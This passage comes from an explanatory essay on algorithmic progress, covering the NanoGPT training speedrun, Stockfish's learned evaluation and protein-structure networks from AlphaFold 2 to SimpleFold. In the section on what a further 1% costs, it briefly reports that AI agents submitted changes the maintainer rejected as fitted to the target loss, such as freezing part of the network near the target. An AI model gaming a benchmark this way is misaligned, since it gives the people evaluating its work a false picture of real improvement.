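| Imported from a paper or library | FlashAttention-3 | 6.7 | 55% |
| Adapted with significant changes | Skip connections from an image network | 3.0 | 32% |
| Invented in the contest | Muon optimizer | 1.6 | 14% |

Because of rounding, these factors multiply to about 32 instead of 31. The shares are based on logarithms, so halving the time counts equally whether it happened early or late.

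METR attributes a factor of about 21 in the speedup to shallow and moderate changes, such as upgrading a library, tuning a setting or adapting a known method. If those factors multiply too, deeper ideas contributed a factor of only about 1.5. Record 12 brought a 30% speedup by adopting FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing attention code. The tool is sophisticated, but its developers had already done the difficult work. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention (Muon), compared with a third of the later ones.

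The newest record found is from June 2026. According to Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), an automated research system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, which makes the program about 35 times as fast as llm.c.

### Muon: evening out the adjustments

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole table of weights at once:

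M ← μM + G

X ← M / ‖M‖

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, five times

W ← W − ηX

W is the table of weights and G is its gradient. M is a running total of gradients in which older ones fade at a rate set by μ. η sets the size of each adjustment to W. The second line divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The constants are a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.

Mathematically, any table is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. A few strong patterns usually dominate a gradient, so the weights would mostly follow those. The third line keeps the patterns but changes each strength s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. Suppose one pattern starts out ten times as strong as another:

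| Round | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 1.109 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.707 |
| 4 | 1.097 | 1.107 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.712 |

After five rounds, both patterns affect the weights about equally. Their strengths never settle at exactly 1, but rough equality is enough, and these constants strengthen weak patterns quickly.

*Muon: An optimizer for hidden layers in neural networks* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced Muon and reported that it improved the contest record by a factor of 1.35. Muon also cut the record for training a network to label CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on an A100. It contains no information about words or pictures and helps with both, so it is efficiency engineering by the two-part test, and a method change. PyTorch recommends Muon only for the two-dimensional tables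 of parameters inside a network, with AdamW for the rest, but that restriction depends on the shape of the parameters, not on what the network is learning about.

Muon's advantage over AdamW seems to shrink in larger models. *Muon*, a set of study notes, cites experiments by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which Muon was 1.3 to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion. *NorMuon* describes a refined version that was 21.74% more efficient than Adam, AdamW's close relative, and 11.31% more efficient than Muon in a test with 1.1 billion parameters. Those figures also imply that plain Muon was roughly 10% more efficient than Adam. Developers of much larger models, including Moonshot with Kimi K2, still use Muon.

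### A kernel that skips half a table

Muon needs fewer steps than AdamW, but each step takes more compute, and according to *Gram Newton-Schulz* this overhead grows rapidly with model size. Most of it comes from the repeated multiplications in the third line, so contributors wrote a special kernel for the product XXᵀ.

If X has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, XXᵀ has 768 × 768 entries, and an ordinary kernel needs about 3.6 billion FLOPs to compute them. The entry in row 5, column 9 equals the one in row 9, column 5, because both come from multiplying rows 5 and 9 of X together. The special kernel computes the entries on one side of the diagonal and copies them to the other, which takes about half as many FLOPs. This is an implementation change, and it would work in any program that multiplies a table by its own transpose.

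Later kernel work brought smaller gains. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that took eight attempts to cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. The system changed how several kernels load data from memory and removed some unnecessary recomputation.

### A table of word pairs

Record 62 introduced the bigram hash embedding, a table indexed by pairs of adjacent tokens. A transformer normally starts with one learned list of numbers for each token, and attention has to work out what "York" means after "New". The bigram table supplies a second list that depends on both tokens:

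1. The program combines the current token and the previous one into a row number, using a fixed formula called a hash.
2. It looks up that row, a list as long as the token's own.
3. Every layer adds the list to the token's data, multiplied by a weight that the layer learns.

GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible pairs, far too many to give each its own row. The hash maps them to a much smaller table, where some pairs share a row. Sharing does little harm because a small number of pairs make up most of any text. Looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic, and the contest rules allow a large table because they limit only the parameters active for each token.

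Every entry in the table starts at zero, and training sets the values stored for phrases like "New York". A linguist who wrote a list of idioms into the program would be doing knowledge engineering. The contributor, by contrast, supplied only the assumption that adjacent tokens often mean something together that they don't mean separately. That assumption also suits computer code, melodies and DNA, but it doesn't suit patient records and would work poorly on raw measurements, which rarely repeat exactly. The table is therefore a borderline case under the two-part test, like convolution, though closer to efficiency engineering than to a list of idioms.

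A follow-up by the contributor dhruvji, *Removing H2D Movement in Bigram Hash Embedding*, kept the table but reduced the data sent from the CPU to the GPUs. Average time fell from 98.13 to 97.91 seconds. This was purely an implementation change, and it would save the same time if the table held data unrelated to language.

### Fewer operations or faster ones

Hans Gundlach, who led *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used AI tools to estimate how many FLOPs each record needed. Nearly all the speedup came from doing fewer operations. Other software gains, such as keeping the chips busier or using numbers with fewer bits, contributed a factor of about 1.1. This division roughly matches the one between method and implementation changes, although the kernel for XXᵀ is an implementation change that also saves operations.

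The factor of 1.1 is small partly because the starting point, Karpathy's llm.c, already used FlashAttention and other well-tuned kernels. To look further back, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000 to $50,000, with the $672 Karpathy spent reproducing it in 2024. He divided out a tenfold improvement in hardware and a threefold cut in operations, which left a factor of about 2.25 for faster software.

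Gundlach acknowledges that this estimate is rough, and it may be too low. He used an H100 peak of 1,979 trillion FLOPs a second, which applies to eight-bit numbers or to matrices with many zeros. The ordinary 16-bit peak is about half that. Using that figure, cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 5.5 instead of ten, and the software gain rises to around four.

On fixed chips, engineers also don't have to adapt kernels to new hardware, as they usually would. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this work doesn't look like algorithmic progress from the outside, because it only keeps utilization steady.

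Gundlach estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a year. The contest achieved a 31-fold gain in under two years, but he spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 because llm.c trained a model of 2019 design and contributors could quickly add improvements that other researchers had since published. A rate of 1.61 compounds to about 28-fold over seven years.

Other estimates are much larger because they start from the original 2019 training run or include more kinds of progress. METR cites one by Parker Whitfill, and Willison (2026) quotes one by Karpathy.

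| Estimate | Starting point | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest, to March 2026 | llm.c, 2024 | Time on the same chips | 31 |
| Gundlach | GPT-2, 2019 | Cost, apparently without cheaper hardware or better data | about 75 |
| Karpathy | GPT-2, 2019 | Full cost, including cheaper hardware and better data | about 600 |
| Whitfill | GPT-2, 2019 | Time on fixed hardware, including faster operations | 707 |

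According to METR, Whitfill and Gundlach agree that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to roughly 33-fold over seven years. Whitfill's total leaves a factor of about 21 for other gains, such as 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention, far more than Gundlach's 2.25 or even a corrected figure of four. So the two agree fairly well about the gains from better methods but not about how inefficiently OpenAI's 2019 program used its hardware.

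### What another 1% costs

In July 2026, METR estimated the human labour behind the later records. Two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records up to April said that six of theirs took about 142 hours. Those six improved the time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort for all the records from their code. After correcting for the model's tendency to underestimate, METR got about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, it rounds the cost of each further 1% to $2,500.

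The hours needed for each 1% improvement hardly changed as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, although METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Invented changes took about eight times as many hours per 1% as imported ideas. Both contributors spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing across all their records, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

METR then compared this cost with that of AI agents, which run experiments and edit code on their own. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would for the same money. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR started six models from record 78 and let each spend up to $10,000 on experiments and model use.

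GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because their apparent gains vanished when METR repeated the runs. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The two strongest, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, improved the record program by about 1.5% and 1%. Their horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
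| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents mostly tuned settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some changes because they were too closely fitted to the target loss, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of the target.

Agents with more computing power have done better but haven't shown much more originality. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents worked on a separate track where only the optimizer and related settings may change. They used about 14,000 H200 hours and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, mostly by combining and tuning published methods. When Prime Intellect required new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline. Recursive's *First Steps Toward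 Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that runs many lines of experiments at once and uses each result to choose the next. At METR's rate, the human labour to achieve its 3% cut in June would have cost about $7,400, but a fair comparison would need to include the cost of the system's failed experiments too.

### Failed ideas, fixed targets and borrowed research

Failures are mostly undocumented, which makes progress look easier than it was. The contributor who set record 58 tried about 30 ideas over three days, and most of them failed.

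A fixed target can also distort what a contest measures. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar contest for models that learn from linked database tables. The record program was 8.11 times as fast as the original. But it had already passed the target by the first scheduled check, and checking took 60% of the measured time, so further improvements in learning would barely have shown up.

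Still, tuning to a target can produce gains that remain when training continues past it. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a contest for models that learn from single tables. The record model kept improving when it trained for longer. After about 71 minutes it scored about 0.82, compared with 0.807 for the original program after a similar time.

The NanoGPT model is tiny by current standards, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, expects that some of its tricks will not work at larger scales. Gundlach found slightly smaller speedups in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but leading models are still far larger. The contest also provides little evidence about improvements whose benefits grow with the amount of computation, and it excludes gains from better data. Gundlach thinks better data could raise the total gain since 2019 from about 30-fold to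 300-fold, though this estimate is very uncertain.

The bigger problem with using the speedrun to predict the effects of a hardware stall is that contributors could borrow from a field that was still getting more computing power. Borrowed ideas supplied more than half of the speedup, and researchers had tested many of them on larger machines. If total computing power stopped growing everywhere, there might be fewer such ideas to borrow, and contributors would have to rely more on their own inventions, which took eight times as much labour per 1% of speedup as borrowed ideas did. They could still do much of that work on a single GPU, as many already did, using all eight only for final tests.

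## Stockfish: chess knowledge and a learned evaluation on ordinary processors

The NanoGPT contestants used eight of the fastest chips on the market. Stockfish, a free chess program, is designed to run only on CPUs, the ordinary processors in laptops and phones, and it has to choose every move before its clock runs out. Until 2020 it evaluated positions using rules written by people. It now uses a neural network, so its history allows a fairly direct comparison of written knowledge and learning where computation is scarce.

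### How the program chooses a move

A chess program searches through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Where it stops, it evaluates the position by giving it a score, usually in pawns, so +1 means White is ahead by about the value of one pawn. It then works backwards from these scores to choose a move, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself.

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose the program has found a move for White that leads to a score of +0.5. It tries a second move and finds that one of Black's replies leads to −1. The second move is therefore worth at most −1, so the program can ignore Black's other replies.

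How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If every position has 35 legal moves, a full search of three moves by each side ends in 35⁶ positions, or 1.8 billion. If the best move always comes first, alpha-beta search needs to examine only about 2 × 35³ of them, or 86,000. Stockfish therefore has rules for trying promising moves early, such as capturing a queen with a pawn.

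### The hand-written evaluation

The old evaluation added up terms, each based on a chess concept. One term was for passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can block or capture as they advance to become queens. Another was for space, the room a side's pieces have behind its own pawns.

Many terms had one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the program blended the two as pieces left the board. For example, if a passed pawn were worth 0.4 in the middlegame and 1.2 in the endgame, it would count as 0.8 halfway between.

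People chose the concepts in Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, but they set the values using both judgement and a good deal of computation. They tested changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays tens of thousands of games between the old version and the new one.

### A network that is cheap to update

Alpha-beta search needs a fast evaluation because it looks at so many positions. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out that even a simple network helps if it judges positions better than the hand-written rules and runs quickly enough. In 2018 Yu Nasu designed such a network for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and called it an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. Stockfish's developers adopted it in August 2020.

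The network's inputs are features that are either on or off. According to Towards Data Science's *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2*, each one indicates whether the king is on a particular square with a particular kind of piece on a second square. There are 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece, and ten kinds of piece (a pawn, knight, bishop, rook or queen of either side), which makes 40,960 features. The original network had 41,024, with one extra slot for each king square. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains that Stockfish never used these slots, which were apparently left over from shogi.

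Each feature has a column of 256 learned numbers. The first layer adds up the columns of the features that are on, and it does this twice, once from the viewpoint of each king. If White moves a knight from g1 to f3, one feature turns off and another turns on in each view. The program subtracts the first feature's column from the 256 totals it already has and adds the second feature's column. For a capture, it also subtracts the captured piece's column.

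| How to compute the first layer for one side | Columns | Additions or subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| Process every feature | 41,024 | 10.5 million |
| Add only the features that are on | up to 30 | up to 7,680 |
| Update after an ordinary move | 2 | 512 |
| Update after a capture | 3 | 768 |

When a king moves, all the features in that side's view change, so the program has to add up the columns again from scratch.

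The two sets of 256 totals then pass through layers with 32, 32 and one output. These layers have only about 17,400 weights, but the program has to compute the layers in full each time. For an ordinary move, they take far more arithmetic than the first layer, which has 10.5 million weights. Like the first layer, the speedrun's table of word pairs has many parameters, but its program reads only a few of them at a time.

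The network has no information about some rules, such as whether a king may still castle. This matters little because the search plays out the legal moves and uses the network only to score the positions where it stops.

### Small whole numbers

Stockfish does all this in integers. Weights have 16 bits in the first layer and eight in the others. Between layers, the program limits values to between 0 and 127 so they fit in eight bits. In the two hidden layers it first divides each total by 64, so a total of 5,000 becomes 78, 20,000 becomes 127 and −300 becomes 0.

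Short numbers suit the vector instructions of modern CPUs, since a 256-bit instruction can handle 32 eight-bit numbers at once but only eight 32-bit ones. Using integers also avoids the rounding errors that could build up with floating-point numbers, as the program adds and subtracts columns millions of times while making and taking back moves. Taking back a move therefore restores exactly the same totals.

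Even so, the network roughly halved Stockfish's speed, from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million.

### How much strength the network added

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%.

In August 2020 the developers compared the network with the hand-written evaluation inside the same program. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* gives the results of two tests:

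| Games | Time for each side | Processor threads | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | 1 | 92.8 ± 2.1 |
| 40,000 | 20 seconds, plus 0.2 per move | 8 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |

Both versions had the same time, so these gains already account for examining fewer positions. The shogi programmer Motohiro Isozaki had predicted a gain of around 100 points, according to *Stockfish NNUE*. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that, with further tuning, Stockfish 12 was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11.

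The developers kept the old evaluation for positions in which one side was far ahead in material, where speed mattered more than accuracy. They removed it in July 2023. It took up about a quarter of the code, and removing it lost 1.7 to 2.4 points in three tests of 100,000 games each. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their explanation, in which they also say they had hoped to find useful ideas in the old code for the network or the search but had not found any.

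The old evaluation was by then about 250 points weaker than the network, according to *SF wiki exploration*, a forum copy of the project's documentation. That figure somewhat overstates learning's advantage, because the developers had stopped improving the old evaluation in 2020. The 2020 tests are a fairer comparison, and if anything they favoured the hand-written rules, which had been tuned for years.

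The newest version, Stockfish 19, was released in September 2026. In its developers' tests it gained up to 44 points over Stockfish 18, which had gained up to 46 over Stockfish 17. These figures are best cases, and they include the effect of every change in a release, including changes to the search. For people who use the program for analysis, time may be a more useful measure. Stockfish's developers say that version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality. The two releases were a little over three years apart, so software alone made analysis roughly 1.75 times faster each year.

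Some recent changes reintroduced chess concepts. Stockfish 18 added threat features, which *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (sscg13, 2025) describes as pairs of pieces in which the first attacks the second one's square. Developers later dropped the threats against kings, which saved 13 MB with no measurable loss of strength. The Stockfish 19 announcement credits new pawn-pair features with making the program stronger.

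### Where the scores came from

In 2020, developers trained a network to evaluate positions using scores from Stockfish itself. The old version searched several moves ahead from each position, applied its hand-written evaluation where the search stopped, and returned the resulting score. The network learned to predict that score without searching, which is why *Chess AI* (2021) compares it to a multiplier of search depth.

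This is a form of distillation, with a slow search as the teacher and a fast network as the student. The network could beat the hand-written rules it learned from because it was trained to match, in a single evaluation, the result of those rules plus a search.

Stockfish's developers then changed the source of the scores used to train its network. Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is an open program that started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Its developers announced in *The importance of open data* (2021) that Stockfish was using a network trained on their data. For Stockfish 14, Stockfish's developers combined billions of positions scored by Leela with billions scored by Stockfish. McMonigle says in *NNUE training set generation* that Leela supplied most of the scores. By version 19, the training set had hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored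 with a Leela network.

Scoring positions takes far longer than training on them. By 2021, developers could train a good network on a graphics chip in a couple of hours. A single machine running Leela at 40,000 positions a second, a typical speed that year, would need about a month to score 100 billion positions once. That month doesn't include the self-play that trained Leela.

### AlphaZero and Leela

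Leela is a public re-creation of AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. Both use a much larger network than Stockfish's and run it on specialised chips (Google's own for AlphaZero, GPUs for Leela). For each position, the network gives a score and a probability for every legal move. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, mostly explores moves with high probabilities or good results so far. It therefore needs to examine far fewer positions, about 40,000 a second for Leela in 2021 compared with Stockfish's 50 million.

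AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against a version of Stockfish with the hand-written evaluation. But *Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022) notes a debate over whether better hardware would have helped Stockfish.

Matches between Stockfish and Leela in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running contest for chess programs, were much closer. These are the results of some of their 100-game finals:

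| Season | Year | Stockfish's evaluation | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2018 | Hand-written | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 15 | 2019 | Hand-written | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| 17 | 2020 | Hand-written | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 18 | 2020 | Hand-written | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| 19 | 2020 | Network | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| 20 | 2020 | Network | 53 | 47 |
| 21 | 2021 | Network | 56 | 44 |
| 28 | 2025 | Network | 57.5 | 42.5 |

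In the four finals with the hand-written evaluation, Stockfish scored 198 points out of 400, just under half. Written chess knowledge and a very fast search had performed about as well as a large learned network. Once Stockfish had a network of its own, it won every final.

In the Season 28 final, Stockfish won 36 games against Leela and lost 21, with 43 draws. Leela lost one of those games on time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Leela did not reach the Season 29 final, in which Stockfish beat Reckless, another program with alpha-beta search and a small network, by 59 to 41. In the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), one user says that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish earlier in the season, and another replies that those games were too few to be meaningful.

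These results do not show which program would win on equal hardware, because there is no obvious way to make a CPU and a GPU equal. Organisers could match them by price, electricity use or operations per second. Prices change, however, and some GPU rents more than doubled in 2026. Stockfish's 2020 network takes about 36,000 operations per position, so 50 million positions a second require at most 1.8 trillion operations a second. An A100's peak is more than 150 times that, so Leela would have to run on a small fraction of an A100 to match Stockfish on this measure. Running both programs on the same chip would not resolve this either, because alpha-beta search makes poor use of a GPU and Leela's network is very slow on a CPU.

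### Sorting the parts

Stockfish mixes both kinds of engineering, and some of its parts fit the two-part test badly.

| Part | States something about chess? | Helps unchanged in an unrelated subject? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | No | Yes | Efficiency (implementation) |
| Updating by columns | No | Yes, if few inputs change at a time | Efficiency (implementation) |
| King-based features | Yes | No, but they help in shogi | Knowledge, of a fairly general sort |
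| Threat and pawn-pair features | Yes | No | Knowledge |
| Move-ordering rules | Some do | Some do | Mixed |
| Endgame tables | Yes | No | Chess facts that a program computed |
| Learned weights | Yes | No | Chess facts that a program learned |

The king-based features rest on the idea that a piece's value depends on where the kings are. Move ordering uses both chess knowledge, such as trying captures of valuable pieces first, and methods that would suit many other games, such as trying a move that worked well elsewhere in the same search.

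Endgame tables list the result of every position with up to seven pieces. A program computes them from the rules by working backwards from checkmate, so, unlike an opening book, they contain no human advice. The learned weights also hold information about chess that nobody wrote down. Neither is knowledge engineering in the sense used here, although both are useless outside chess.

### Did learning win, or did chess knowledge make it affordable?

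The equal-time tests are the best evidence that learning outperformed hand-written knowledge even on limited hardware. The network beat a mature hand-written evaluation by about 90 points while examining half as many positions, and three years later the developers could delete the old code with almost no loss of playing strength. In his account of chess, Sutton stresses deep search on ever faster machines, but in Stockfish a learned evaluation replaced human expertise on the machines people already had.

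Chess knowledge arguably also made the network fast enough to be practical. Indexing every feature by the king's square gives the first layer 64 times as many parameters without adding arithmetic to an ordinary move. Good move ordering reduces the number of positions the search must evaluate, so each evaluation can take longer. The threat and pawn features show that developers still gain from choosing which relationships to encode in the network's input. But the Elo figures for whole releases do not show how much each of these contributes. Comparing networks with and without king-based features, at equal time, would give better evidence.

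These claims are more compatible than they seem. People still choose which facts about a position the network receives, such as which pieces attack which, but training now determines how much those facts are worth. In the old evaluation, setting those values took years of tuning.

However, computation was limited only for the finished program. Volunteers have given Fishtest more than 20,900 years of processor time, and Leela's scores come from a much larger network that had to be trained on GPUs. Stockfish's first network was trained without Leela's scores, but it learned from searches that relied on the hand-written evaluation.

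## Protein structure prediction: physical knowledge built in and taken out

Biologists who study protein shapes can't generate as much data as they need, the way Stockfish's developers could with scored chess positions. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment takes months to years. By 2021 laboratories had worked out about 100,000 shapes, while billions of sequences were known. With so few examples to learn from, Google DeepMind built a good deal of what people know about proteins and geometry into its network AlphaFold 2, which worked extremely well. AlphaFold 2 is probably the strongest case for knowledge engineering in modern AI.

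The network receives a protein's sequence of amino acids (called "residues" once in the chain) and predicts the coordinates of every atom heavier than hydrogen. A contest called CASP tests such programs every two years on unpublished structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms in the 2020 contest, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

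AlphaFold 2's designers put their knowledge into its inputs and architecture, and it won without simulating physics. Researchers had tried simulation for decades, but even a medium-sized protein took too much computation, and their models of the forces were not accurate enough. AlphaFold 2 places hydrogen bonds well even though it has no formula for scoring them.

### What AlphaFold 2 built in

The first piece of knowledge comes from evolution. Suppose residue 12 has a positive charge, residue 80 has a negative one, and the two attract each other in the folded protein. A mutation that flips one charge is more likely to survive if the other flips too. In a table of related sequences from many species, columns 12 and 80 therefore tend to change together, which suggests that the residues touch. AlphaFold 2 looks up such a table for every protein. During training, its designers hid some entries,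 and the network learned to fill them in. They did not specify which correlations it should look for.

The second piece is about distances. For every pair of residues, the network keeps a list of numbers describing how the two are related. These lists cannot vary independently. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C are at most 11 apart. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates each pair using the triangles it belongs to. Leaving out some scaling steps, one of these updates is:

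z_ij ← z_ij + f(Σ_k a_ik · b_jk)

Here z_ij is the list for residues i and j, a and b are lists that the network computes from the other pairs, and f is a learned function. The sum runs over all choices of the third residue k. This formula makes the rule about distances easy to learn, but doesn't guarantee that the result satisfies it. It also requires a lot of computation, because a protein with 384 residues has 147,456 pairs and about 57 million combinations of a pair with a third residue.

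The third piece is rotation. A rotated protein is still the same protein, so its predicted structure should rotate with it. A function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every rotation g, meaning that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. The last part of AlphaFold 2 gives each residue its own position and orientation, and its attention step compares residues by the squared distances between points attached to them. For example, the squared distance between (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) is 25. A quarter turn moves the points to (0, 3, 0) and (−4, 0, 0), and the squared distance is still 25. Because rotation doesn't change these distances, the network doesn't have to learn that the direction a protein faces is irrelevant.

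The rule about rotation is close to convolution on the scale from efficiency to knowledge engineering, since it holds for every molecule and for most solid objects. Triangles suit many problems about points in space. The table of related sequences is plainly knowledge of biology and would not help with a molecule that did not evolve.

Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, or 1,400 core-days. DeepSeek-V3's main run took about 110,000 chip-days on much faster chips.

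### Which parts mattered

In an ablation, which removes part of a system to measure its effect, Jumper and colleagues reran the network on the contest proteins without one or both of two large sequence databases, BFD and MGnify. Average accuracy, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 0.4 points without BFD, 0.7 without MGnify and 6.1 without both. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins, but it fell by more than 20 points for a few. The network needs roughly 30 related sequences, and those beyond about 100 add little.

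AlphaFold 2 updates pairs using triangles in two ways, with the formula above and with a form of attention. The two are partly redundant, since networks with only one were still highly accurate, though less so than networks with both.

The elaborate geometry of the last part mattered least. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing most of that part's complexity had only a modest effect on accuracy.

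### What AlphaFold 3 took out

AlphaFold 3 was designed to predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The knowledge of amino acids built into AlphaFold 2 made this harder, because it described each residue by the position and orientation of its backbone, and a drug molecule has no such backbone. Abramson and colleagues replaced the last part of AlphaFold 2 with a diffusion model, a general method also common in image generation. In training, a program adds random noise to the true positions of the atoms, and the network learns to remove it. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps.

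This let them drop the residue frames, the equivariance and the penalties for chemically impossible bonds. They replaced the equivariance by training the network on randomly rotated structures. They also cut the processing of related sequences from 48 blocks to four, but largely kept the 48 blocks that update pairs through triangles.

AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than its predecessors on single proteins as well as on complexes, so the missing geometry did no obvious harm. But it predicted plausible but false structure for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. The remedy was to supplement the training data with predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 that still had the geometry built in. Those predictions show such regions as long loose loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to predict them that way.

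### SimpleFold and its training data

Apple's SimpleFold goes much further. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, removed the table of related sequences, the pair lists and the triangles, and left a transformer much like those that generate images. Training works on a mixture of true positions and noise:

x_t = t · x + (1 − t) · ε

x is an atom's true position, ε is random noise, and t runs from 0 to 1. The network sees x_t and learns to predict x − ε, the direction from noise to truth. If a coordinate is really 10 and the noise is −2, then at t = 0.25 the network sees 1 and should answer 12. Moving the remaining 0.75 of the way at that rate leads to 10.

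The table gives average TM-scores, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the overall shape matches. ESMFold is a useful comparison because it gets its sequence information from the same family of language models as SimpleFold but keeps pairs and triangles.

| System | Table of related sequences | Triangles | CAMEO22 (183 proteins) | CASP14 (70 harder proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
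| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 1.6 billion | No | No | 0.835 | 0.712 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million | No | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

The largest SimpleFold reaches 97% of AlphaFold 2's score on the easier set but only 85% on the harder one. ESMFold falls just as far behind on the harder set even though it has triangle updates, so the missing sequences are a more likely cause of the gap than the missing triangle updates. This comparison is loose because the systems also differ in size and training data.

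Making SimpleFold larger helped a lot at first. Going from 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters on the same data raised its CASP14 score by 0.101. Nearly doubling the size from there, with about four times as much data, raised the score by only 0.008.

Wang and colleagues present SimpleFold as a challenge to domain-specific designs, which is fair for its architecture but less so for its training data. Only about 160,000 of its training structures came from experiments. The largest model also learned from about 8.6 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, so about 98% of its examples came from networks with triangle updates built in. This is distillation, and SimpleFold may well have learned from those predictions some of what people built into the networks that made them. AlphaFold 2 also trained on predictions, about 356,000 of its own, but Jumper and colleagues report that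 it reached high accuracy when trained on experimental structures alone. A fairer test of the two designs would train both only on experimental structures.

SimpleFold also uses more knowledge of proteins than its name suggests. It groups atoms by residue and restricts some attention to nearby residues. It labels each atom with its position in a typical shape of its amino acid, which a rule-based chemistry program supplies. Its separate language model, with 3 billion parameters, was already trained on a huge number of protein sequences, so the data also provides information about evolution.

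### Most newer systems keep the triangles

SimpleFold's design has not become standard so far. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) describes AlphaFold 3 and three newer systems, Protenix, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE, as all computing lists for pairs and then generating a structure from them. Biohub (2026), the research organisation that developed ESMFold2, kept the lists for pairs even though it built the system on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. It claims that ESMFold2 leads standard tests of how proteins bind to each other.

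Other researchers have trimmed or enlarged the design. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) drops triangle attention, keeps the update in the formula above, which takes less compute, and performs as well as AlphaFold 3's design with 34% fewer GPU-days of training. *SeedFold* (2025) describes a model with about a billion parameters that keeps the triangle operations. It was trained on 26.5 million examples, most of them predicted structures, and reportedly beats AlphaFold 3 on most protein tasks. *Pearl* (2025) puts equivariance back into the diffusion step to learn more from each example.

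In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that developed AlphaFold 3 with DeepMind, announced that its new system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of how drugs bind to proteins. The result is hard to use as evidence for either side, because the figure is the company's own and a gain in accuracy does not show how much knowledge is built into the design.

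Efficiency engineers have also worked on triangle attention. The compute it needs grows with the cube of the sequence length, so doubling the length takes eight times as much. *TurboPairFormer* (2026) adapts ideas from FlashAttention to make a faster triangle attention kernel for H100-type chips. The kernel contains no facts about proteins, but it is useful only to people who have chosen to build triangles into their models.

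### Why knowledge saves data and computation

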